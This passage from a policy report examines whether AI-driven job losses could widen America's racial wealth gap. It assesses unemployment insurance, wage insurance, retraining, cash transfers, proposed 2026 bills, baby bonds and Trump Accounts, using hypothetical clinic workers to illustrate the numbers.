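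Most of these changes in pay were small and temporary, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of a layoff. The same researchers therefore looked at people who began receiving unemployment benefits. Household income fell by about 25% and stayed low for a year. Black and Hispanic households again cut their spending more than White households did, but their cuts were about 30% larger rather than twice as large. The gap may be smaller because modest savings can cover a month of reduced income, but few families have enough to cover a year of it.

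The researchers also estimated that White households would pay 0.7% of their lifetime spending to be free of temporary swings in income, Hispanic households 1.4% and Black households 1.8%. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, that is $350, $700 or $900 a year. They say these may be upper limits, partly because the model ignores the value of the free time people gain when they work fewer hours.

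### What savings do for pay

Layoffs often lower people's pay for years. Manning and Aguirre cite studies that found losses lasting more than a decade, and in some cases up to 20 years. The findings for younger workers are more mixed. Kletzer and Fairlie found that young men who lost their jobs earned 18.3% less at first and 9.1% less after five years. With the same percentage losses, a receptionist on $38,000 would lose almost $7,000 in the first year and $3,500 in the fifth. If the loss shrank evenly, the total over the five years would be about $26,000.

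Some workers recover from job loss much better than others. Farber found that people aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44. Neffke and colleagues found that people who moved into more skilled work caught up with their old earnings path within seven years, while those who moved into less skilled work never did. A secretary who ends up as a cashier could therefore be worse off for the rest of her career.

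Savings ought to help, because someone who can pay the rent can wait for a better job. But the evidence that waiting leads to better pay is weak:

- Card and colleagues found that severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer, but brought no meaningful gain in wages.
- In Austria, Nekoei and Weber found that nine extra weeks of unemployment benefit raised pay in the next job by 0.5%. On $38,000 that is $190 a year.
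- In Germany, Schmieder and colleagues found that longer benefits lowered pay slightly, perhaps because employers are wary of people who have been out of work for a long time.

Savings seem to do more for job security. Figueiredo and colleagues found that losing a job cut people's chances of having a permanent contract by 19% within a year and 12% after five years. The drop was considerably smaller for those who received a lump sum, which helped people who were short of cash twice as much as it helped others.

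So Lee's $40,000 would probably keep Lee out of debt and might help Lee wait for a permanent job, but it is unlikely to lead to a much higher salary than Morgan's. The losses compound mainly through spending, debt and insecure work. A wage loss also reduces later wealth, most of all when a family has to spend its savings. Missed contributions are small by comparison, since at 6% of pay the $26,000 loss would reduce them by about $1,600.

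### McKinsey's $43 billion

In December 2023, McKinsey's *The impact of generative AI on Black communities* put the possible effect on the racial wealth gap at $43 billion a year by 2045. The calculation has four steps:

1. Generative AI creates about $7 trillion of wealth a year worldwide.
2. Almost $2 trillion of it goes to the United States, in line with the country's share of world output.
3. Nearly $500 billion of that becomes household wealth, an average of $3,400 for each of the 143.4 million households expected in 2045.
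4. Black households receive $27 billion if the new wealth follows the present distribution of wealth, compared with about $70 billion if they gain at the average rate. The difference is $43 billion.

McKinsey's *Gen AI and the racial wealth gap* charts the last step. Dividing by the implied number of Black households, about 20.6 million, gives roughly $1,300 each, $2,100 less than the average for all households.

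The article confusingly says that Black Americans capture only about 38 cents of every dollar of new household wealth, which would be nearly three times their share of the population. The figure appears to be $27 billion divided by $70 billion, so it means 38 cents for every dollar that Black households would get with an average share. The article also describes the $43 billion shortfall from an average share as the change in the gap between Black and White households.

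The bigger limitation is that McKinsey's result follows almost directly from its assumption that new wealth goes to the people who already hold wealth. The assumption is reasonable, but it isn't specific to AI. Under it, any technology that created $500 billion would give Black households 38% of an average gain.

The assumption may even be too generous. If all the new wealth came from rising share prices and Black families owned the same 1% to 1.5% of family-held stock as in 2022, they would receive $5 billion to $7.5 billion, and the shortfall would be more than $60 billion. If competition passed most of the gains on to customers, the shortfall would be much smaller. The $7 trillion in the first step is even less certain, and halving it would halve every amount calculated from it.

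The calculation contains no job losses, so it can't show whether the losses compound. According to the article's separate discussion of jobs, 24% of Black workers and 20% of White workers in 2022 were in occupations where machines could do more than three-quarters of the work. That supports some overlap by race between exposed jobs and little capital, but the four-point difference is small.

The article also suggests that generative AI could limit promotion for Black workers without a college degree. About 74% of Black workers have no degree, and one in eight of those workers had moved into what McKinsey calls a "gateway" or "target" job in the previous five years. These jobs pay more than $42,000 without requiring a degree, and many are in customer support, production supervision and office work. McKinsey thinks generative AI may be able to do about half of these jobs between 2030 and 2060.

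If those jobs disappeared, a worker earning $30,000 could lose a future raise without ever being laid off. For someone who saves 6% of pay, a $12,000 raise would have added $720 a year in savings. That loss would compound over a career, and the usual displacement statistics would not include it.

### The Leadership Conference's case

*AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* (Humber, Pappoe and Pantoja-Benavides, 2026), a report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, makes the most explicit claim that AI's harms compound. It concerns software that landlords, lenders and employers use to screen applicants, rather than the automation of jobs. The report argues that this software learns from records shaped by discrimination and then repeats that discrimination across millions of decisions.

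The Leadership Conference's *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* (2026) draws on earlier studies and interviews with people of colour who believed that AI systems had affected their search for work, housing or credit. Some interviewees described one rejection leading to another problem, such as taking on more credit after being turned down for housing.

Interviews like these can show how one setback can cause the next, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose people who already believed that AI had harmed them. Most participants also hadn't known that AI was involved in the decisions, so it is hard to tell whether a human landlord would have decided differently. Some of the statistics aren't independent evidence either. The 24% figure for Black workers in highly automatable jobs appears here too, and it matches McKinsey's.

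Losing a job could do lasting damage through a person's credit record. Suppose Morgan pays the rent late twice after the layoff. If the landlord reports this to a credit bureau, the next landlord's screening software may reject Morgan, even after Morgan has found work. Lee, who sold some shares and paid on time, has a clean record. The Leadership Conference's *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* summary warns that most landlords use credit reports and may treat any late rent payment as disqualifying. It favors having lenders use bank transaction data, with the applicant's consent, because the data don't become a permanent part of the credit file. The summary does not estimate the effects of AI on jobs or share prices.

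The report concludes that AI is likely to widen the racial wealth gap without safeguards but could help narrow it with them.

### Is class the real dividing line?

One objection is that race and sex are distractions from the real division, between people with money and people without. McKinsey's recent projections give this objection a lot of support. Gioino reports that lower-wage workers are 7.6 times as likely as higher-wage workers to need a new occupation by 2035, while Black and Latino workers are only 1.2 times as likely as White workers to need one. Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70% of declining employment to be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs.

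Low-paid workers would also find it harder to change occupations. Among people who may need to switch, about 10% of those earning less than $38,000 could move into a growing job with little retraining and no pay cut, compared with almost 40% of those in the top wage bracket.

The 7.6 and the 1.2 aren't quite comparable, because the first compares the two ends of the pay scale and the second compares groups that each include people at every level of pay. But the difference is too large for this to explain it. Ganong and colleagues' study also supports the reply, since it found that households with similar savings reacted similarly to a loss of income, whatever their race.

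But income is a poor guide to wealth. Ganong and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic households have less liquid wealth than White households with the same income. A programme that looked only at earnings would treat two families on $60,000 alike, even if one had six months of expenses in the bank and the other had two weeks. They also warn against reading their results as a "horse race between liquid assets or race", because discrimination has affected who has assets.

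Class also fails to predict whose jobs are exposed to AI software. A roofer and a secretary may have the same income and savings, but only the secretary's work closely resembles what a chatbot does. Women hold most jobs like the secretary's, which is why they make up 86% of the vulnerable group in Manning and Aguirre's data. Kneebone and Holmes found that lower-income workers as a whole are less likely than others to hold highly exposed jobs.

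The reply is therefore mostly right about how to design help but wrong about whom AI affects. Exposure depends largely on occupation, which differs greatly between women and men. How much a loss hurts depends largely on liquid wealth, and most of the effect of race on that harm seems to come through wealth. A policy that reached families with few savings would therefore reach a disproportionate number of Black and Hispanic families without using race as a criterion.

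### Four tests for a policy

The evidence suggests four questions to ask of any policy meant to help people with exposed jobs and little capital:

1. **Does it reach exposed workers?** That includes clerks at universities and state agencies, who would get nothing from a scheme that only covers private companies, and young people whom employers never hired.
2. **Does it reach families with little capital?** Liquid savings are the best guide. Income misses differences between families with the same pay, and net worth counts a house that a family can't quickly spend.
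3. **Does it pay when the loss occurs?** Ganong and colleagues report that 58% of Black households and 33% of White households have less than two weeks' income in liquid savings. Many of them would have missed a rent payment before a cheque arrived two months later. Earnings losses can also last for years, so a single early payment may be too little.
4. **Does it grow with AI profits?** Suppose a policy pays $3,000 a year. It covers half of a $6,000 wage loss, but only a quarter if AI advances and the loss doubles. Money from a tax on wages would also shrink just as more people needed it.

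Few policies are likely to pass all four tests. Cash paid after a layoff arrives when people need it, but the amount usually doesn't depend on how much AI companies earn. Shares rise with profits, but a family may have to sell them in a bad year, when the price is low.

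## Does support for displaced workers reach those with the least savings?

After the clinic lays them off, Lee and Morgan would probably both apply for unemployment insurance, a weekly payment that replaces part of a lost wage. Savings don't affect the payment, so Morgan, who owns no shares, would get the same amount as Lee, who owns $40,000 worth. But most unemployed Americans don't receive unemployment insurance.

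### Who gets unemployment insurance

Each state runs its own unemployment insurance scheme within federal rules. To qualify, a worker usually must have earned enough over a year-long "base period", have lost the job through no fault of their own, and be looking for another. Most states replace roughly half of previous pay, up to a weekly cap, for up to 26 weeks. A worker who earned $38,000 a year would get about $365 a week, or less in the few Southern states that have long capped payments below $300.

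In 2022 the government asked people who were unemployed, and had worked in the past year, whether they had applied for benefits and received any. These results come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023):

| Unemployed people | Applied | Received benefits | Applicants who received benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 14.2% | 55% |
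| White | 24% | 13.6% | 57% |
| Black | 32% | 15.4% | 49% |
| Asian | 27% | 17.1% | Too few to report |
| Hispanic | 22% | 9.7% | 45% |
| Men | 27% | 15.7% | 58% |
| Women | 24% | 12.4% | 51% |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 8% | 3.0% | 38% |

Given the size of the samples, the bureau sees little difference by race or sex in these figures. The figures also include people who are still partway through a period of unemployment. Only 8% of those unemployed for less than five weeks had received anything, compared with 26% of those unemployed for at least 27 weeks. A group whose members stay unemployed longer will therefore look better served than it is, which may inflate the figure for Black workers.

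Studies that start from job loss find a large racial gap in unemployment benefits. Kuka and Stuart (2025), in *Racial inequality in unemployment insurance receipt*, found that Black workers who leave or lose a job are 30% less likely than White workers to receive benefits, and receive 46% less money. In an earlier version (2021), the gap in the likelihood of receiving benefits was 24%, and most of it came from people who probably qualified but didn't get them. Lower past earnings and living in the South explained about half of that difference in take-up.

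Black workers who claim are also entitled to less. *Racial Inequality in the U.S. Unemployment Insurance System* (Skandalis, Marinescu and Massenkoff, 2022) estimates the gap at 18.3%. Differences between state rules alone produce a gap of 8.4% for people with the same work history. A federal minimum could therefore remove part of the racial gap without mentioning race, but it would do little for people who qualify and never claim.

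All the survey figures are probably too low, because people under-report benefits. Skandalis and colleagues cite a finding that one large Census Bureau survey misses 40% of the money paid out. But the National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2022), an advocacy group, reports that an average of only 27% of unemployed people received benefits from 2011 to 2019.

### Why part-time, new and gig workers miss out

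More than half of the unemployed people who hadn't applied for unemployment benefits in 2022 thought they weren't eligible, and many were probably right. States usually judge eligibility by earnings in the first four of the last five completed quarters, which leaves out the most recent pay. Someone who starts a first job in October and loses it in January therefore has no earnings that count. Many states now offer such workers a second calculation that includes recent pay, but a few months of it may still be too little to qualify.

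Part-time workers earn less in the base period, and some states refuse benefits to anyone seeking only part-time work. Gig workers usually count as self-employed, so nobody pays unemployment tax on their earnings. Even people who qualify can lose their benefits if they don't meet online reporting rules, which NELP says shut out rural residents and people without a computer.

The largest gap in support is among young people who have never been hired, because they have no previous wage for unemployment insurance to replace.

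### Wage insurance

Unemployment insurance stops when a person finds work, even if the job pays badly. Yet most of what displaced workers lose comes from lower pay in their next job, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a Chicago Fed article. Wage insurance pays part of the difference between the old wage and the new one.

The American version was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. A group of workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Department of Labor, which had to certify that trade had caused the layoffs. Workers aged 50 or over who then took a lower-paid job, at up to $50,000 a year, could claim half the difference between their old and new pay for two years, up to $10,000 in total. If Morgan were 52 and went from $38,000 a year to $30,000, the programme would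 pay $4,000 a year. The department stopped certifying new groups in July 2022, when the programme's authority lapsed.

Workers had to be at least 50 when they lost their jobs to qualify for wage insurance. This allowed a good test of whether it works, because workers who lose a job just after turning 50 are otherwise much like those who lose one just before. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared the two groups using Census Bureau earnings records. Those eligible went back to work sooner and had earned about $18,000 more after four years, mostly because they spent less time without a job. The researchers estimated that the programme paid for itself, since people who work sooner pay more tax and draw fewer benefits.

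NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* runs the same comparison on workers whose petitions the department had denied, for whom turning 50 should have made no difference. In its chart, the line for these workers stays near zero for five quarters, then falls to about −$14,000 by the sixteenth. A downward drift can't have created the gain, but it suggests that the four-year figure is imprecise.

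Wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find any job. It also works better when a shock hits a few industries than when it hits every office at once, because it relies on encouraging people to accept available jobs.

### Retraining

TAA also paid for up to three years of training and for extended unemployment benefits during that time. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that petitions were assigned almost at random to the department's investigators, some of whom approved more than others. Workers with a lenient investigator were therefore more likely to get help for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

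Approved workers gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than they otherwise would have. By then the yearly gain had fallen to zero. If they saved 6% of the extra money, they would have $3,000 more in savings, before investment growth.

The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites a 2012 evaluation and three earlier ones that found the programme ineffective. Those studies compared participants with similar people who didn't take part, but people with poor prospects may be the most likely to sign up for two years of classes. A study that ends after a few years will also count the pay lost during training and miss much of the later gain. Hyman's result is more convincing, though it describes people whose cases could have been approved or denied, and TAA mostly helped factory workers rather than clerks.

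A study of Virginia records by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) suggests that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects. If so, wage insurance looks better for a family with no savings, because workers don't have to go months without a wage to receive it.

### Cash without conditions

The best American evidence on unconditional cash comes from a trial run by OpenResearch, a non-profit. It randomly chose 1,000 low-income people in two states to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

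Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that people given $12,000 a year had about $2,000 less in other income than the control group, so the payments left them roughly $10,000 a year better off. Recipients also worked one to two hours a week less and were about four percentage points less likely to be in the labour force.

Recipients spent more in most categories, mainly on everyday goods and services, and only slightly more on education and durable goods. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but not afterwards. The trial provides limited evidence on how to help displaced workers, because 58% of participants had a job when it began and eligibility did not depend on having lost one.

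### Benefits that count savings

When insurance runs out, or never starts, families turn to programmes for people on low incomes. Several of these have asset limits, so a family with savings above a set amount gets nothing until it has spent the excess.

| Programme | Limit | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplemental Security Income (disabled or older people) | $2,000 for one person, $3,000 for a couple | Unchanged since 1989 |
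| Food stamps (SNAP) | $3,000, or $4,500 with an older or disabled member | Limits to September 2026; most states have waived them for many households |
| Cash welfare (TANF) | Each state sets its own, often $1,000 to $3,000 | Some states have none |
| Unemployment insurance | None | |

SNAP's asset limits exclude a family's home and most retirement accounts. In a state that applies the limits, Lee's $30,000 in a workplace plan wouldn't count, but the $10,000 in directly held shares would, so Lee would have to sell $7,000 of them and spend the money before getting benefits. Morgan would qualify at once. The limits direct help towards people with less, but they count the liquid savings that protect a family's spending while excluding its house.

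Asset limits can also undo the benefit of other support. A disabled person who saved three monthly payments of $1,000 would exceed the limit for Supplemental Security Income, unless a law exempted the money. The limit discourages people from building the savings they would need in the next crisis.

### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a draft that Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released on 23 October. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, replace 75% of the worker's pay in their best recent quarter, and set its benefit cap no lower than two-thirds of the state's average wage. It would also count earnings from the latest completed quarter and protect people who want part-time work of at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours. On a $38,000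 salary, the weekly payment would rise from about $365 to $548.

A new bill would create a "jobseeker's allowance" for people outside the unemployment insurance system, including gig workers, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. The allowance could be the first help available to some young people who have never been hired. Workers displaced by technology could get up to 26 extra weeks of "transition wages" while retraining. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

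Other bills focus on how to fund support for workers. Representative Greg Casar's bill, introduced on 7 August, would tax AI tokens, the small units of text that models process. If AI caused mass unemployment, the revenue would pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). In September, Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) announced a proposed trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. A companion to Wyden's bill would tax data centre operators, end some of their tax breaks and spend the money on worker assistance.

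AI companies seem to have played a small part in these bills. Microsoft backed the bipartisan Workforce Transparency Act, which Senator Mark Warner (2026) promoted in April, but that bill would improve data on AI and jobs without paying anyone.

None of these bills had become law by late October. Any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Blake reported that Wyden's bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Senate. Democrats then won both houses in November, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). That has improved the bill's odds, though President Trump could still veto it.

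A programme only for people displaced by AI would need a way to identify them. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), officials could use a factory's lost orders as evidence. If a clinic buys software, loses a contract and lets three receptionists go, nobody can say which of them AI replaced. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes strengthening support for people who lose a job for any reason, which would avoid this problem. That seems better for workers with no savings, who can't wait months for a ruling.

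### The four tests, and who owns what afterwards

| Measure | Reaches exposed workers? | Reaches families with little capital? | Pays when the loss occurs? | Grows with AI profits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Laid-off staff, including public clerks, but not people never hired | In principle; many don't receive it | Within weeks, for about six months | No; employers' payroll taxes fund it |
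| Wage insurance, as in TAA | Only over-50s who lost jobs to trade | Yes, if they find work | Once the new job starts, for two years | No |
| Retraining | Yes, if the new job is safer | Only with income support | Most of the gain comes years later | No |
| Unconditional cash | Anyone the scheme includes | Yes, if aimed at them | Every month, loss or no loss | Only if its funding does |

The token tax, the Kelly fund and the data centre tax would tie the funding to AI, so there could be more money when more people needed it. But each worker's payment would still depend on their previous wage or a fixed allowance, and would not rise with profits.

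None of these measures gives anyone shares, but they affect who keeps them. If the family with $16,500 of shares loses $20,000 of income in a year and gets no help, it sells all its shares and borrows $3,500. If insurance replaces half the lost pay, the family sells $10,000 of shares and keeps $6,500. If insurance replaces 75%, as in Wyden's draft, and the state's cap allows it, the family sells $5,000 and keeps $11,500. At that rate, a family with no shares would borrow $5,000 instead of $20,000, but would still own nothing that rises in value with AI profits.

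## Can investment accounts for children narrow the ownership gap?

Unemployment insurance can help a family keep its shares, but most Black and Hispanic families owned no shares in 2022. Under the best-known American proposals for giving such families capital, the government pays money into an investment account when a child is born, and the child gets it as an adult. Connecticut has done this for babies from poorer families since 2023. In July 2026, the federal government started a version for families at every income.

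### Baby bonds

The economists Darrick Hamilton and William Darity set out the idea of baby bonds in *Can Baby Bonds Eliminate the Racial Wealth Gap in Putative Post-Racial America?* A baby bond is a public trust fund for a newborn. The lower the family's net worth, the larger the deposit. Financial Advisor's *Baby Bonds Creators Explain How to Shrink U.S. Wealth Gap* puts the average deposit at $25,000 and the maximum at $60,000. The government manages the money until the child grows up. Recipients can then use it for things that tend to build wealth, such as a home, an education or a business.

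The case for baby bonds is that wealth gaps come mostly from what people start with. *Ten Solutions to Bridge the Racial Wealth Divide* (2020), which Hamilton co-wrote, traces the racial gap to the unequal distribution of inherited advantage. A young couple whose parents pay the deposit on a house buys a home years before a couple who have to save for it. A baby bond would act as an inheritance for people whose parents have nothing to leave.

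*“Baby bonds” would dramatically reduce racial wealth inequality* summarises a study by Naomi Zewde, then a researcher at the Center on Poverty and Social Policy, of how baby bonds would change the racial wealth gap. Zewde used survey data on Americans who were 18 to 25 in 2015 to estimate what they would have owned if each had received a bond at birth, worth up to $50,000 for the poorest. In the survey, the median White young adult had about $46,000 and the median Black young adult about $2,900, a ratio of 16 to 1. With the bonds, the medians would have been about $79,000 and $58,000, a ratio of 1.4 to 1, and the dollar gap would have fallen from $43,000 to $21,000.

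This estimate is an upper bound because Zewde added the bonds to people's existing wealth. Some parents might save less for a child who has a bond, and somebody would have to pay the taxes that fund the bonds. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so an average deposit of $25,000 would cost about $90 billion a year.

The simulation also stops when recipients get the money. *Would Baby Bonds Reduce Racial Retirement Wealth Inequality?* describes how poorer recipients may then have to spend it on immediate needs while richer ones leave theirs invested, which would widen the gap again by retirement. But poorer recipients would also have started with more, so the paper treats the net effect on retirement wealth as uncertain.

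Baby bonds also look more effective when judged by median wealth than by mean wealth. The gap in mean wealth between White and Black families was well over $1 million in 2025, and a deposit of $60,000 would barely change it. Baby bonds could bring the typical Black young adult's wealth close to that of the typical White young adult, but most company shares would still belong to a small number of very rich families.

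### Connecticut's version

Connecticut automatically invests $3,200 for every baby whose birth is covered by HUSKY, the state's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. Between the ages of 18 and 30, the child can spend the money on a home or a business in Connecticut, on education or job training, or on retirement savings. According to the Connecticut Office of the Treasurer's *CT Baby Bonds Turns Two* (2025), the programme enrolled more than 33,000 children in its first two years, and its assets grew from $398 million to $485 million. At that pace, it would have about 56,000 children by December 2026.

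The programme covers babies whose mothers are on Medicaid, who make up more than half of those born in Connecticut, CT Mirror reports. The initial funding of about $400 million is meant to cover 12 years of births. But the $3,200 deposit for each child is only about an eighth of the average that Hamilton and Darity had in mind. The state projects that each child will have between $11,000 and $24,000, depending on when they use the money, which implies growth of about 7% a year.

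Medicaid coverage at birth is easy to check, but it reflects a family's income only at that time. A bookkeeper might lose her job to software when her son is two. If she earned too much for Medicaid when he was born, he gets nothing, however poor the family becomes.

### Trump Accounts

Congress created Trump Accounts in the tax law of July 2025, and they opened a year later. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one. The IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A* (2025) gives the main rules:

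- The government deposits $1,000, once, for US citizens born from 2025 to 2028.
- Relatives, friends and employers can add up to $5,000 a year between them, a limit that rises with inflation after 2027. Employers can give up to $2,500 of this, free of income tax for the employee.
- Governments and charities can give money to whole groups of children outside that limit.
- The money has to go into funds that track an index of mostly American companies, with yearly fees of no more than 0.1%.
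- Nobody can take money out until January of the year the child turns 18. After that, most of the rules for ordinary retirement accounts apply.

The IRS's proposed rules, *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026), confirm that funds for a single industry don't qualify, so parents can't choose an AI fund. The accounts will still hold shares in AI companies. At late-2025 weights, about $330 of a $1,000 deposit in an S&P 500 index fund would go into seven big technology companies.

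Few parents signed up for Trump Accounts at first. The Treasury had processed about 5.6 million forms, though 73.4 million children were eligible, when it decided to open the rest of the accounts itself (Tronco, 2026, *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account*). By December 2026, nearly 70 million accounts existed, and more than 27 million of them held a total of over $9 billion.

Only about 1.7 million children had received the $1,000 deposit, roughly a quarter of those eligible, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). The obstacle is paperwork, since an adult has to both claim the account and request the deposit on a separate tax form, as IANS's *Over $1 billion contributed to Trump accounts for children* (2026) explains. In a September survey that EconoTimes cites, 65% of parents whose children qualified for the $1,000 knew the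 accounts existed.

Opening accounts automatically doesn't ensure that children eventually receive the money. Britain's Child Trust Fund gave most children born between September 2002 and January 2011 at least £250, and more to those in poorer families. The government opened accounts for children whose parents had not done so, but by 2024 hundreds of thousands of account holders had reached adulthood without claiming their money. Connecticut enrolls eligible children automatically at birth, but it will have to find them again when they are adults.

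Private donors have put much more into Trump Accounts than the government has. The government has deposited $1.7 billion for 1.7 million children, and more than 3 million friends and relatives have given just over $1 billion. Most of the remaining $6 billion or so must be philanthropy. Computer company founder Michael Dell and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion, or $250 each for 25 million children aged ten or under. There are 27 million funded accounts, so the typical one probably holds little more than the Dells' $250.

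The Dells limited their gift to postcodes with a median household income below $150,000, which includes most American postcodes. SpaceX and its founder, Elon Musk, have promised two shares to every active account, according to *Trump Accounts explained* (Revell, 2026), so families who never claim an account will not receive them.

### Equal deposits and unequal top-ups

Suppose Lee, Morgan and a doctor at their clinic each have a baby in 2026. The shares return 5% a year after inflation, and each family adds a fixed amount at the end of every year for 18 years:

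balance at 18 = $1,000 × 1.05^18 + yearly top-up × (1.05^18 − 1) ÷ 0.05

The first multiplier is about 2.41 and the second about 28.1. The last two rows of the table show other deposits growing at the same rate:

| Account | Yearly top-up | Balance at 18, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan, if Morgan never claims the $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Morgan, if Morgan claims it | $0 | $2,400 |
| Lee | $300 | $10,800 |
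| The doctor | $5,000 | $143,100 |
| Connecticut's $3,200 | $0 | $7,700 |
| The largest baby bond, $60,000 | $0 | $144,400 |

The doctor's child ends up with 59 times as much as Morgan's, although the government gave them both the same amount. The largest baby bond would give the poorest child almost exactly what the federal account gives a child whose parents pay in the maximum. (Hamilton and Darity expected a lower, guaranteed return. At 2% a year the bond would reach about $86,000.)

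The government's own calculator projects much larger balances. Tronco reports that it shows the $1,000 alone growing to $243,000 by age 55, assuming that shares return more than 10% every year. At 5% a year after inflation, the same deposit would be worth about $14,600 in today's money.

Erick Russell, Connecticut's treasurer, argues that Trump Accounts will widen the wealth gap. He estimates that a wealthy family could build up $150,000 by the time its child is 30, while a child from a low-income family would have about $2,500. These are reasonable forecasts of account balances, but they overstate the programme's effect on the gap, because the wealthy family would probably have saved much of its $5,000 a year elsewhere. If every family claimed the $1,000 deposit, the deposit alone would narrow the ratio between the two children's wealth but leave the dollar gap unchanged.

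The programme can widen the gap by giving better-off families money they would not otherwise have received. Some of it comes from tax advantages, which are worth most to people who can pay in the most, and some comes from employers, whose contributions go only to parents who work for a participating company. Tronco counts more than 70 companies that have signed up. If poorer parents are less likely to complete the forms, even the equal deposit will go disproportionately to richer children.

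The early data don't show how large these effects are. According to *Trump Accounts draw $125 million in contributions in first five days* (Datoc, 2026), 60% of family contributions in that period were below $100 and 70% were below $250. So most givers resemble Lee more than the doctor, but one family that pays in $5,000 adds as much as 50 that give $100. The Treasury says that 86% of participants come from families earning less than $200,000 (PLANADVISER, *Trump Accounts to Boost Kids’ Financial Know-How, per Bessent*). Roughly the same share of all American households earn less than that, and the figure doesn't show whether families earning $40,000 sign up as often as those earning $180,000.

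American retirement plans are a better guide, because they also combine tax breaks, voluntary saving and employer contributions, and they have existed for decades. Yet White families are still far more likely than Black families to have a retirement account, and they typically hold much more in it. Unlike these plans, Trump Accounts give everyone a starting sum, but that $1,000 is small compared with the top-ups allowed.

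### Why the rules don't mention race

A government programme that paid Black children more than White children would be the most direct way to narrow the racial gap, but American courts would almost certainly block it. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection subjects rules based on race to "strict scrutiny", which means the government must prove that it has a compelling reason for the rule and that the rule goes no further than necessary.

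In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a city's scheme to steer building contracts to minority-owned firms, holding that a general history of discrimination did not justify it. *Adarand v. Peña* (1995) extended strict scrutiny to federal programmes, and in 2023 the court ended race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. When Congress offered debt relief to farmers from minority groups in 2021, federal judges stopped the payments within months, and Congress repealed the scheme in 2022.

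Hamilton also gave a political reason in an interview for BloombergQuint's *‘Baby Bonds’ Could Help the U.S. Wealth Gap* (2019), saying that the country wasn't ready for race-specific policies. He supports reparations, but said that in the meantime government could do things that are "race-neutral but will have disparate racial impact". Basing a policy on wealth does this better than basing it on income, because Black and Hispanic families tend to have less saved than White families with the same income.

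Income is much easier to measure than wealth, though, because most parents report it on a tax return every year and almost nobody reports their net worth. Senator Cory Booker's baby bond bill therefore bases payments on income. It would deposit $1,000 at birth and up to $2,000 a year afterwards, with the most going to the poorest families. At a 5% return, a child who got the full amount every year would have about $58,700 at 18. If a parent lost a job to AI when the child was seven, the next year's deposit would go up, which can't happen with Connecticut's single deposit.

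A law that never mentions race can still be challenged if lawmakers chose it for its racial effect, and Hamilton's remarks are the kind of evidence an opponent would quote. Courts have so far been fairly tolerant of such laws. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about a selective school in Virginia, where parents claimed that the board had adopted race-neutral admission rules to change the school's racial mix.

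### Who is helped, and when

Children's accounts fail two of the four tests for helping people with exposed jobs and little capital. They give nothing to the workers AI is displacing now, and they don't pay out when a family loses its income. The first children in Connecticut's programme cannot use their money until July 2041. The first children to get the federal $1,000 deposit in a Trump Account cannot withdraw money until January 2043, when a secretary who is 50 today will be 66. Older children can withdraw sooner, but they got no federal deposit.

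For a family with little savings, adding to a Trump Account could make a layoff worse. If Morgan had put $300 a year into the child's account for five years, that $1,500 would not be available for rent. Families with less than two weeks' income saved are better off keeping spare money where they can reach it.

The restrictions continue into adulthood. Withdrawals before age 59½ generally carry a 10% tax on top of income tax, with exceptions for things like college costs and a first home. Another exception covers emergencies, such as an imminent eviction, but only up to $1,000 a year.

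The accounts do better on the other tests. Baby bonds and Connecticut's programme are designed to reach families with little capital, and Connecticut's doesn't depend on parents filling in forms. The $1,000 federal deposit would reach these families too if parents claimed it. Trump Accounts are better suited to sharing in AI profits because all the money is in company shares. A baby bond with a low guaranteed return would be safer, but it would miss most of the gains from a boom.

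Children have to wait years for the money in these accounts, but gaps in ownership take decades to close whatever the policy. The proportion of Black families who owned any shares took 33 years to rise from 11% to 38%. An account opened in 2026 also buys shares at 2026 prices, so the child benefits if AI raises their value between now and 2043. If AI has made work scarce by then, owning shares will matter more than it does today.

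This is a good reason to start early, but also to make large deposits. Drawing 4% a year would give an adult $96 from an account of $2,400 and nearly $5,800 from the largest baby bond, at $144,400. Four years of $1,000 deposits for every newborn would cost about $14 billion, or 0.02% of the value of the shares that American households own. Eighteen years of baby bonds averaging $25,000 would cost $1.6 trillion before any growth. If the government put all of it into shares, they would equal 2.4% of the value of the shares households own today, about four times what the poorer half of Americans own now.

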